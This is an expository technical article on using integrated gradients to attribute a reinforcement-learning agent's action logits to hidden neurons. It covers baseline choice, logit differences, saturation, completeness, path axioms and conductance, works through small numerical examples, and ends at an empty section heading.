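# Integrated gradients from an agent's action logits to its hidden neurons, and the choice of baseline

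## Action logits, hidden neurons and the problem of dividing credit

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a change in a neural network's output among the units that produced it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it to explain predictions by their inputs, for instance by finding which pixels of a photograph led an image classifier to its label. The same calculation can start at any layer of the network. In an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and picks actions, it gives each neuron in a chosen layer a signed number, called an attribution, for how much that neuron raised or lowered the score of an action. Using attributions to explain why the agent jumped rather than waited takes some care, because "the score of an action" and "how much a neuron contributed" can each mean several things.

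### From observation to action

A policy network is the part of an agent that turns an observation, such as a video frame or a list of sensor readings, into a choice among actions. Each of its layers computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between the observation and the output are hidden layers, their units are hidden neurons, and a neuron's output on a given observation is its activation.

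The last layer puts out one raw number per available action, the action logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

πₖ = exp(Fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ)

Here Fₖ is the logit of action k and πₖ its probability. The agent then draws an action at random with these probabilities, or simply takes the likeliest. (All this supposes a finite list of actions. A controller that puts out joint torques has no logits, though one could attribute the torque itself in much the same way.)

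To study one hidden layer, an analyst splits the network at that layer. A(x) is the list of the layer's activations on observation x, and F is everything downstream of the layer, the policy head, so the logits are F(A(x)). Because F takes only activations as input, the analyst can give it activations that no observation would produce and still get logits. This holds only if every path from the observation to the logits passes through the chosen layer. If a connection skips the layer, or memory carries over from earlier time steps, F has an extra input, and the analyst has to hold it fixed or include it in the attribution.

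Many agents also compute a value, an estimate of future reward, from the same hidden layers. Attributing the value to hidden neurons doesn't show which neurons affect the choice of action, because a neuron can greatly raise the value without changing that choice.

### Why one logit is a poor target

Suppose an agent has two actions, jump and wait, and three neurons in the layer under study. Neuron a₁ responds to a gap ahead, a₂ to an enemy ahead and a₃ to the brightness of the screen. The policy head is:

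F(jump) = min(a₁ + a₂, 1) + 5a₃

F(wait) = 5a₃

With all three activations at 1, the logits are 6 and 5, and softmax gives jumping a probability of about 73%. Setting a₃ to 0 lowers the logits to 1 and 0, but the probability of jumping is still 73%. Softmax cancels any amount t that all the logits share, because the factor exp(t) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. Yet brightness supplied 5 of the jump logit's original 6.

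Adding a shared amount to every logit changes the attributions only if that amount varies with the activations. A fixed constant has no gradient and cancels out of any change in the output. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) state that adding the same arbitrary function to every logit can make the gradients of individual logits arbitrary without changing the probabilities or the training loss. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

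Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class logit. The classifier's probabilities did not change, but Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to weight hidden activations into a heatmap, now highlighted the upper left corner of the picture whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. The added term came from hidden neurons, as in the brightness neuron example.

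Lerma and Lucas think this could conceivably happen without tampering, because the training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities and so doesn't penalize a term shared by all the logits. The same is true of any policy trained only through its action probabilities. But Srinivas and Fleuret point out that logit gradients in ordinary classifiers look orderly and seem explanatory, which is odd if they can be arbitrary. They hypothesize that the logits also carry information about how typical an input is of each class, and in their experiments on image classifiers, strengthening that link made the gradients more interpretable. So a single logit is probably meaningful in most trained networks, though it may mix the reasons for a choice with information that has no effect on the choice.

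Subtracting one logit from the other removes the problem. In the example, F(jump) − F(wait) = min(a₁ + a₂, 1), which doesn't depend on brightness. The difference is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two actions' probabilities, so a difference of 1 means that the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to jump as to wait. Using the difference takes no extra work, because its gradient is the difference of the two logits' gradients.

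With more than two actions, the analyst has to choose which alternative to compare against, and the attribution depends on that choice. The neurons that made the agent jump rather than wait may not be the ones that made it jump rather than turn back. If no single alternative stands out, the analyst can subtract the mean of all the logits, which also cancels the terms they share. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does something similar for questions with four possible answers. It measures the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the change in the mean logit, because a component may support the correct answer by lowering the other three logits.

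Attributing the action's probability instead of its logit is another option, which Lerma and Lucas favour. The probability is also unaffected by terms shared across the logits, but it flattens out near certainty. The slope of πₖ with respect to its own logit is πₖ(1 − πₖ), which is 0.25 when the probability is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so gradients shrink as the agent becomes more certain of an action. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, located the relevant parts of the input better from logits than from probabilities.

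The choice between probabilities and logits also matters in language models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-2 XL during factual recall and measured the effect on both probability and logit difference. The last token of the sentence's subject got far more weight with probability. The ratio expressing this emphasis was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference under one way of corrupting the prompt, and 1.74 and 0.77 under another. None of these networks is an agent, but the flattening is a property of softmax, so it also occurs in an agent's softmax.

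### Two simple scores

The gradient of an output with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the output changes when that neuron's activation changes slightly and the rest of the layer stays fixed. If raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit difference by 0.03, the gradient is 3. One backward pass through the policy head gives the gradient for every neuron in the layer.

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron, not how much the neuron contributes, because a neuron with a steep gradient can have an activation of zero. The activation alone doesn't measure contribution either. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) notes that a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so the size of its activation cannot show whether it pushes the output up or down. The obvious step is to multiply the gradient by the activation.

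For a linear policy head, gradient times activation divides the credit exactly. If the logit difference is b + Σ wᵢaᵢ, then neuron i has gradient wᵢ and score wᵢaᵢ, and the scores add up to the output minus the constant b. Sundararajan and colleagues note that people routinely inspect these products when debugging linear models, and that gradients are the natural substitute for the coefficients in a deep network. In many agents the last hidden layer feeds the logits through a single linear map, so the main remaining question for that layer is which baseline to use. Dividing credit becomes difficult one layer earlier.

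The other simple score comes from ablation, which replaces one neuron's activation with a fixed value, reruns the policy head and measures how far the output falls. The fixed value is often zero or the neuron's mean over many observations. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the mean slightly more principled, since a zero activation has no special meaning. Gradient times activation estimates the effect of zero ablation with little compute. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order approximation of the change in output when the input goes to zero. This approximation assumes that the slope at the current point stays the same all the way to zero.

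That assumption can fail badly. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10, whose output is max(x − 10, 0). At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation credits x with 10.1, about a hundred times the whole output, and assigns −10 to the bias so that the two sum to the output. At x = 9.9 it gives x no credit. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.1 in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second.

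### Saturation and redundancy

The opposite error is to miss a contribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues give a tiny network in which the input x first becomes y = 2x, and y then becomes z = min(y, 1). (Their text and the conference version, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019), both print max instead of min, but only min gives the results they state.) At x = 0, y and z are both 0. At x = 1, y is 2 and z is 1. Since z stopped rising once y reached 1, the gradient of z with respect to y is now zero. Gradient times activation is therefore 2 × 0 = 0, which gives y no credit, even though x affects z only through y and z has risen from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. The neuron has already moved the output as far as it can, so the gradient at the end point is zero even though the output depends on the neuron.

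Ablation handles this case: setting y to 0 lowers z to 0, so y gets a score of 1. With a second neuron, however, ablation fails too. The preference for jumping in the earlier example, min(a₁ + a₂, 1), is the same function as the network Shrikumar and colleagues use to show this. When a gap and an enemy are both in view, a₁ and a₂ are both 1. Both gradients are zero because the sum is well above the ceiling, and setting either neuron to 0 changes nothing because the other still holds the output at 1. Both methods therefore give both neurons a score of zero and attribute none of the preference for jumping to the layer, even though setting both neurons to 0 together removes the preference.

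Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an OR gate, and trained networks contain similar ones. In language models, researchers have found backup attention heads, which take over when an ablation disables the head that normally does the job. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation made the original head look less than a third as important as it was.

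AND gates cause the opposite problem. If the output is min(a₁, a₂) and both activations are 1, ablating either neuron reduces the output to 0, so each gets a score of 1. The ablation scores add up to 2 here and to 0 for the OR gate, while the total to be divided is 1 in both cases. Ablating the neurons one after the other, without restoring the first, does make the scores add up to 1, but the scores then depend on the order. In the OR gate, the first removal leaves the output unchanged and the second lowers it by 1, so the neuron removed second gets all the credit, even though nothing in the network favours one order over the other.

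All these scores rest on a comparison, which is sometimes implicit. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when we blame a cause, we imagine its absence. Gradient times activation implicitly compares every neuron with a reference of zero. Shrikumar and colleagues make the same point about gradient times input, and they advise anyone choosing a reference to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

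The question of credit becomes definite once we choose a reference state of the layer, called the baseline. The logit difference has one value at the baseline and another at A(x), the activations the agent actually had. We want to know how much of the change between these two values is due to each neuron, with the shares adding up to the whole change. Integrated gradients finds the shares by adding up the gradients along a path from the baseline to A(x). In the saturated example, the slope is 1 while y rises from 0 to 1 and zero while it rises from 1 to 2, so y receives its full share of 1.

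## Integrated gradients along a path of activations

Let h stand for the activations the agent had on an observation, b for the baseline, and D(h) for the logit difference that the policy head computes from h. Integrated gradients moves all the neurons of the layer from b to h at once, along a straight line called the joint layer path. A number α measures progress along the line. The layer's state is b + α(h − b), which is b when α is 0 and h when α is 1. The attribution of neuron i is:

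IGᵢ = (hᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂D/∂hᵢ (b + α(h − b)) dα

The integral is the average of neuron i's gradient along the line, and the factor in front of it is how far the neuron travels. With a zero baseline this is gradient times activation, except that an average over the whole path takes the place of the gradient at the end point. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote the formula for a network's inputs. It carries over unchanged, because activations are the inputs of the policy head. (Moving the observation instead of the activations would usually trace a curved path through the layer.)

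### A worked example

Take a layer of two neurons and this policy head:

F(jump) = h₁h₂

F(wait) = h₂

On this observation, h = (2, 1). The jump logit is 2, the wait logit is 1, and D = h₁h₂ − h₂ = 1, so the agent jumps with a probability of about 73%. Gating and attention layers multiply activations like this, though plain ReLU layers don't. The example uses a product to keep the arithmetic short.

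Let the baseline be (0, 0), where both logits are 0 and the agent has no preference. Along the path, h₁ = 2α and h₂ = α. The gradient of D with respect to h₁ is h₂, which averages 1/2 along the path. Since h₁ increases by 2, neuron 1's attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The gradient with respect to h₂ is h₁ − 1, which equals 2α − 1 on the path. It rises from −1 to 1 and averages 0, so neuron 2's attribution is 0.

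Neuron 2 gets zero for the logit difference because it raises both logits by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels it. Attributing the logits separately gives each neuron 1 for the jump logit, while for the wait logit neuron 1 gets 0 and neuron 2 gets 1. From the logit difference alone, an analyst can't tell a neuron like neuron 2 from one that affects neither logit, so it is worth keeping the separate attributions too.

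### Completeness

The two attributions sum to 1, which is D(h) − D(b). This property is completeness, and it follows from ordinary calculus. Let g(α) = D(b + α(h − b)), the logit difference as a function of progress along the path. By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (hᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂D/∂hᵢ (b + α(h − b))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the attributions sum to g(1) − g(0), which is D(h) − D(b). In the example, g(α) = 2α² − α. It falls to −1/8 at α = 1/4, where the agent would slightly prefer to wait, and then rises to 1 at α = 1. The same argument works for any smooth curve from b to h, and this general result is the fundamental theorem for line integrals.

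The proof assumes that D has a gradient along the path, but a network with ReLUs has kinks where the gradient doesn't exist. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that the function be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase, for example, rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas repair the proof by requiring the function to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit on how steeply it can change, and to have a gradient at almost every point of the path itself.

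Common networks meet the first condition, but the second can fail. The AND gate of the previous section, min(a₁, a₂), has no gradient where a₁ = a₂. If both activations are 1 and the baseline is zero, the whole path lies on those points. Software still returns an answer, because deep-learning libraries usually set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. Under that convention, integrated gradients gives all the credit to a₁ if the gate is written as a₁ − ReLU(a₁ − a₂), but to a₂ if it is written as a₂ − ReLU(a₂ − a₁).

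Exact ties are rare with real activations, but near-ties have a similar effect. At (1, 1.01) the first neuron is smaller along the whole path and gets all the attribution, while at (1, 0.99) the second does. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that attributions may change arbitrarily fast with the input when a network contains ReLU or max functions, but that their rate of change is bounded when the network's gradient varies smoothly. So a large difference between the attributions of two nearly identical observations need not reflect a real difference in what the agent was doing.

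The OR gate, min(a₁ + a₂, 1), does not have this problem. When both activations are 1, the output's slope with respect to each neuron is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so integrated gradients attributes 1/2 to each neuron. Gradient times activation and single-neuron ablation both attributed 0 to them.

### Interactions between neurons

Ablation gives different numbers for the jump and wait example. Setting only neuron 1 to 0 gives D(0, 1) = −1, a fall of 2. Setting only neuron 2 to 0 gives D(2, 0) = 0, a fall of 1. The two falls sum to 3, but setting both neurons to 0 lowers D by only 1. Gradient times activation also gives 2 and 1, because D is linear in each neuron when the other is held fixed.

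The product term accounts for the gap. At h = (2, 1), D is the sum of h₁h₂ = 2 and −h₂ = −1. As with the AND gate, zeroing either neuron removes the whole product, so the sum of the ablation scores counts it twice. Integrated gradients splits the product equally, giving 1 to each neuron, and assigns the −1 to neuron 2.

Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure different things. If neuron 2 failed, the probability of jumping would drop from 73% to 50%, which its attribution of 0 doesn't reflect. However, ablation scores can't be used as shares of the total.

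Integrated gradients splits a product of powers among its variables in proportion to their exponents, with each variable measured from its baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) works out this rule for powers of any size. For h₁³h₂, neuron 1 gets three quarters of the credit. In the paper's example, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the first variable gets 100/101. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over all the orders in which the variables could switch from baseline to actual value, splits every such product equally among its variables, whatever their exponents. The two methods agree on the jump and wait example because both exponents are 1.

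The even split comes from taking the straight line. Suppose the path first raises neuron 1 from 0 to 2 and only then raises neuron 2. During the first leg h₂ is 0, so D doesn't change and neuron 1 gets an attribution of 0. During the second leg the gradient for neuron 2 is 2 − 1 = 1, and its attribution is 1. In the reverse order, neuron 2 gets −1 on the first leg and neuron 1 gets 2 on the second.

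| Score | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Zeroing one neuron at a time | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients (straight line) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Path that raises neuron 1 first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Path that raises neuron 2 first | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Lerma and Lucas illustrate this geometrically for a product x₁x₂. With x₁ on the horizontal axis, the credit to x₁ is the area under the path and the credit to x₂ is the area above it. Completeness fixes the total area, but bending the path moves area from one to the other. In the jump and wait example, neuron 1's credit can be anything from 0 to 2, even if neither neuron's activation reverses direction along the path.

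### Computing the integral

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues use the right-hand end of each step. With ten steps, the points are α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and their mean is 0.55 instead of 0.5. Neuron 1 then gets 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 and neuron 2 gets 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1. The sum is 1.2 instead of 1, so the completeness error is 0.2. In this example the error is 2/m, so reducing it to 5% takes 40 steps.

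The midpoints of the same ten steps, 0.05 to 0.95, average exactly 0.5 and give the exact attributions, 1 and 0, with no extra computation. Midpoints are exact whenever the gradients change linearly along the path. A new implementation should probably use them.

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error of a Riemann sum that uses left-hand end points. The bound is half the sum, over all steps, of the integrand's rate of change times the square of the step's width.

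In the jump and wait example, the integrand for the whole sum is 4α − 1, which changes at a rate of 4, so the error bound for ten steps is ½ × 10 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.2. The actual error is also 0.2, because left-hand points give 0.9 and −0.1, which sum to 0.8 instead of 1. With equal steps, doubling the number of steps halves the bound, and placing more points where the gradient changes quickly lowers it further.

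The bound assumes that the gradient changes smoothly. In a policy head made of linear maps and ReLUs, the gradient is constant between kinks and jumps at each one, so the bound comes out as zero and leaves out the error from the jumps, which is the only error. Each jump adds an error of at most its size times the step width if the gradient is sampled at an end point of each step, and at most half that if it is sampled at the midpoint.

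Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of its target, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model, which they describe as highly nonlinear. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of uncertainty in a language model, used 512 points for 123 of its reference prompts and 2,048 for the other five. For an agent, the method takes a modest amount of compute, because each step needs only one forward and one backward pass through the policy head, and the backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron in the layer. Zeroing the neurons one at a time takes a forward pass for each, so a layer of 1,000 neurons needs 1,000 passes, compared with 100 for 50 steps of integrated gradients.

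The standard check is to compare the sum of the attributions with D(h) − D(b) and add steps if they differ. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this completeness error equals the numerical error in the integral of the total. The check can miss errors in individual neurons' attributions because they can cancel in the sum. For example, if the logit difference were h₁² − h₂², with both neurons at 1 and a baseline of 0, ten right-hand steps would give attributions of 1.1 and −1.1 instead of 1 and −1. The sum would be correct at 0, but each attribution would be off by 10%.

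A better check is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) ran a similar check on 16,384 routes through an image classifier, using 1,012 pictures of the digit 3. The completeness error was already below 1% of the output change at the smallest number of steps, but the ranking of the routes needed more steps to settle. At 64 steps, the top routes overlapped by more than 0.9 with those at 512 steps on the vast majority of images.

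Passing either check shows that the arithmetic is right, but not that the path was sensible, because every path in the table above satisfies completeness. A curved path also has a source of error that the straight line doesn't. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which bends the path to follow causal relations among the inputs, has to estimate both the gradient and the path's direction numerically at each step.

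### Axioms borrowed from cost sharing

The formula for integrated gradients is older than deep learning. Economists who study cost sharing ask how the users of a joint project, such as a water system, should divide its cost. The cost depends on everyone's demands together, as a logit depends on all the neurons together, and the baseline is zero demand from every user. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1974. All demands grow from zero in fixed proportion, and each user pays the marginal cost of their own demand along the way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write out this charge for a differentiable cost function and get exactly the formula for integrated gradients.

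Sundararajan and colleagues took from this literature the habit of arguing from axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have. They had found that they couldn't tell by experiment whether a strange attribution came from the model, the altered data or the attribution method. Translated to hidden neurons, their axioms are:

- Sensitivity, in two parts. If the baseline and the actual activations differ in a single neuron and the output differs too, that neuron must get a nonzero score. And a neuron that the output never depends on must get zero.
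- Implementation invariance. Two policy heads that compute the same logits from every possible set of activations must give the same attributions, however their weights differ.
- Linearity. The attributions for a weighted sum of outputs must be the same weighted sum of the attributions.
- Completeness.
- Symmetry. If swapping two neurons never changes the output, and the two have equal activations and equal baselines, they must get equal scores.

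Plain gradients fail the first part of sensitivity when a neuron saturates. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT method fails implementation invariance because it sends finite differences backwards through the network layer by layer. The chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences, so the result depends on how the network arranges its intermediate steps. Linearity matters most in practice for comparing actions, because it guarantees that attributing the difference between two logits gives the same result as subtracting their attributions.

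### Is the straight line the only choice?

Sundararajan and colleagues made two uniqueness claims, neither of which holds as stated. The first was that path methods, which add up gradients along some path from baseline to actual values, are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second part of sensitivity. For this they cited a theorem that Eric Friedman proved for cost sharing in 2004. The second claim was that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

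The problem with the first, as Lundstrom and colleagues explain, is that Friedman's theorem is about costs, which never fall when demand rises, and it allows only shares of zero or more. A logit can fall as a neuron's activation rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and allowing this admits methods that the theorem excluded.

Their counterexample uses the output x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and actual values of (1, 0). The path goes through (0, 1) and then (1, 1). On the first leg, x₂ rises while x₁ is 0, so the output stays at 0. On the second, x₁ rises while x₂ is 1, and x₁ gets a score of 1. On the third, x₂ falls back to 0 and gets a score of −1. The method satisfies all four axioms, yet it gives x₂ a negative score even though x₂ and the output are both 0 at each end of the path. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no variable backtracks, and averages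 over such paths, none of which could produce a negative score here.

Lundstrom and colleagues make the claim hold by adding a fifth axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no variable may get a negative score if the output never falls as the variables move from the baseline towards their actual values. For smooth functions, the only methods that satisfy all five axioms are averages over monotone paths, and the result extends to ReLU networks under a technical condition. Without the fifth axiom, it is an open question whether every method that satisfies the other four is an average over paths, monotone or not.

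So even after the repair, a whole family of methods satisfies the widely shared axioms. The family includes the Shapley value, which averages over paths that change one neuron at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives everything to x₁, which is smaller all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each variable 1/2. They concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective". They object to the Shapley value mostly on practical grounds, because the number of orderings is enormous and because it feeds the network unfamiliar mixtures of baseline and actual values.

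The second claim fails because the symmetry axiom applies only to two neurons with equal activations and equal baselines. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that satisfies the axiom by being straight in those cases, but is curved in others. In the jump and wait example, the activations are 2 and 1, so symmetry does not restrict the path. Lerma and Lucas admit that their path is artificial and see no reason to use it instead of the straight line.

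*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a less artificial alternative, a path that adapts to the model to reduce noise, and argues that it also preserves symmetry. This path has a drawback for comparing actions because, if it depends on the output being explained, the jump and wait logits can have different paths. Subtracting their attributions then won't necessarily give the attributions of the difference between the logits.

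Stronger axioms do single out the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that among methods using a single monotone path, integrated gradients is the only one that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that changing units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the scores. This is reasonable to require for hidden neurons. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change how the agent acts, so the scale of the neuron's activation is arbitrary and shouldn't affect its score. The restriction to a single path is harder to justify on principle, though it means the scores take little compute.

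Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also show that integrated gradients is the only attribution method that satisfies certain axioms, but these axioms are less obviously right. One is proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the variables, each variable must get credit in proportion to its value. This suits investors who put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say it seems less sensible in machine learning. They think it "unlikely that there is a single best attribution method".

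Another argument for the straight line is specific to hidden layers. A layer's activations form a vector, which an analyst could describe using axes other than the individual neurons. If one axis runs straight from the baseline b to the actual state h, the two differ only in their position u along that axis, so u should get all the credit. The straight line gives u all the credit because only u changes along it.

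No other monotone path meets this requirement. Let v be the distance from the line, and take the output uv², which is 0 at both ends. On any monotone path u keeps rising, so u gets positive credit wherever the path leaves the line. Because the output is 0 at both ends, the other coordinates must get an equal amount of negative credit. Averaging over several paths can't cancel this, since the sign is the same for all of them. So within the family that Lundstrom and colleagues identified, only the straight line meets the requirement.

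How useful this is depends on whether the choice of axes is arbitrary. It may be arbitrary in layers that only add vectors and pass them on. In a ReLU layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes special. Anyone asking about individual neurons has also already chosen those axes.

In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that once the path is fixed, a set of axioms close to the ones above allows only one way to divide the credit, which is to add up each variable's gradient times its movement along the path. The choice of path, including the baseline, remains open. Sarpong and Commey still list the 2017 uniqueness result in their survey, but they similarly conclude that agreement among several sets of axioms "does not make the operator assumption-free".

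One can also reject completeness itself. The integral gives the gradient near the baseline as much weight as the gradient near h, even though the agent may never enter a state near the baseline. In the jump and wait example, neuron 2 scores 0 only because its push towards waiting in the first half of the path offsets its push towards jumping in the second. Someone who wants to know what the neuron does at h has little reason to care about the first half, and ablating the neuron shows what happens when it fails. Completeness is useful when the scores have to be shares of a known total. Without that total, scores of 0.5 on two different observations have no common scale.

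## Four ways to apply the method to a hidden neuron

Sundararajan and colleagues defined integrated gradients for a network's inputs. Other researchers have since extended it to hidden neurons in several ways. These extensions often share a name but can give the same neuron different scores. Four of them are conductance, IG-inputs, IG-activations and the joint layer path. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the first three in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and warn that they need not satisfy the original axioms.

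A small example shows how they differ. Suppose the agent observes only one number x, the width of a gap ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1. The layer has two neurons, y₁ = x and y₂ = x², and the logit difference between jumping and waiting is y₁y₂. When x goes from 0 to 1, so do both neurons and the logit difference, which leaves a total change of 1 to divide between the neurons.

The joint layer path leaves out x and runs straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in activation space. Each neuron's gradient is the other neuron's activation, which averages 1/2 along the line, so each neuron gets 1/2. The agent could never be in most of the states on this line. For instance, y₂ is always 0.25 when y₁ is 0.5, but the line passes through (0.5, 0.5).

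### Conductance

Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, moves the observation instead and lets the layer follow. The observation goes in a straight line from a baseline observation x′ to the actual observation x. Ordinary integrated gradients would give input j, such as one pixel, this score:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂D/∂xⱼ dα

The gradient here is the one at x′ + α(x − x′). If the input can affect the logits only through the layer under study, the chain rule splits this gradient into one term per neuron:

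∂D/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ ∂D/∂hᵢ × ∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ

Putting one term of this sum back into the integral gives the part of input j's credit that flows through neuron i. These parts form a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Each row adds up to the input's ordinary attribution, and each column adds up to the neuron's conductance. Since the row totals add up to the change in the logit difference between x′ and x, the column totals do too. So conductance satisfies completeness at every layer that all paths from the observation pass through.

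Filling in the whole table takes a lot of computation because it needs the gradient of every neuron with respect to every input, which requires a separate backward pass for each neuron at each step. Dhamdhere and colleagues write that their TensorFlow version "didn't scale very well", so they limited one of their tests to 100 images. Lundstrom and colleagues suspect that the cause is standard software, which is designed to compute the gradient of one output with respect to many inputs rather than the gradients of many outputs.

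An analyst who only wants the column totals can skip the table, as Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed. Write hᵢ(α) for neuron i's activation when the observation has covered a fraction α of its path. Input j moves at the constant rate xⱼ − x′ⱼ, so this factor can go inside the integral, and the sum over inputs can come first. By the chain rule again, that sum is the rate at which the neuron itself changes:

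Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ = dhᵢ/dα

What remains is a much simpler formula:

Conductanceᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂D/∂hᵢ × dhᵢ/dα dα

This is a path integral over the layer's activations, like the joint layer path, but the path is the curve that the layer really follows as the observation changes. A program can approximate it with m steps by adding up gradient times change:

Conductanceᵢ ≈ Σₖ ∂D/∂hᵢ (at step k) × (hᵢ at step k − hᵢ at step k − 1)

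In the example, y₁ rises at a constant rate of 1 and its gradient is y₂ = α², so its conductance is the average of α², which is 1/3. y₂ rises at a rate of 2α and its gradient is y₁ = α, so its conductance is the average of 2α², which is 2/3. y₂ gets more credit because most of its rise comes late, when y₁ is high and a small increase in y₂ raises the logit difference more.

With ten steps, the sum above gives 0.385 and 0.715, which add up to 1.1. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step gives 0.335 and 0.665, which add up to exactly 1, and the only extra work is one gradient at the baseline. (The exact total is special to products of two neurons, but the averaging should usually help wherever the gradient changes smoothly.)

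The faster form was still slow when Shrikumar and colleagues timed their version on a classifier of handwritten digits. It took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, while DeepLIFT took 15 seconds. Using ten times as many steps only roughly doubled the time, perhaps because each batch held the steps for a single image, and they expected better batching to help. They called their version Neuron Integrated Gradients, but the scores it computes are conductance.

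### Credit for neurons that end where they began

Lundstrom and colleagues note that the layer's curve need not be monotone, because a neuron's activation can rise and then fall while the observation moves steadily. If the second neuron of the example is changed to y₂ = 4x(1 − x), it is 0 at both ends of the path and peaks at 1 in the middle. The logit difference y₁y₂ is then also 0 at both ends. y₁ gets a conductance of 2/3 and y₂ gets −2/3, even though the total change to divide between them is 0.

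So conductance can give a nonzero attribution to a neuron that was inactive on both the actual and baseline observations. It also violates non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues added to repair the uniqueness claim for path methods. In this example, the joint layer path gives both neurons zero attribution.

Whether the nonzero scores are a fault depends on the observations. If x is the width of a gap, a medium gap is an ordinary situation, and y₂ does push towards jumping there. If the path fades a video frame in from black, the intermediate frames are dim pictures that the agent never sees in play, so a neuron that responds only to dim pictures could get a large score.

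### Which part of the observation a neuron's credit comes from

The cells of the full table link neurons to parts of the observation. For example, summing a column over only the pixels that show an enemy gives the part of the neuron's conductance that comes from the enemy. Lundstrom and colleagues estimate these partial sums with only one additional forward pass per step. At each step, they shift only the chosen region slightly towards its final values, measure how much each neuron changes, and multiply that change by the neuron's gradient. To check whether there are enough steps, they suggest confirming that the scores for the region and the rest of the picture add up to the neuron's conductance.

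They tried this with the image classifier ResNet-152 on a photograph of two traffic lights. They ranked the neurons of one convolutional layer by the credit that came from a box around the right-hand light, then set the top 1% to zero. The classifier's confidence hardly changed, from 0.981 to 0.996, but the input-level attributions moved from the right-hand light to the left-hand one. When they zeroed the top 1% by total conductance instead, confidence fell to 0.939 and the attributions scattered across the picture. One photograph is weak evidence, and the output was the classifier's confidence, not a logit difference. Still, the same calculation could separate the neurons through which an enemy affected an agent's choice from those through which a gap did.

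### Internal influence and IG-inputs

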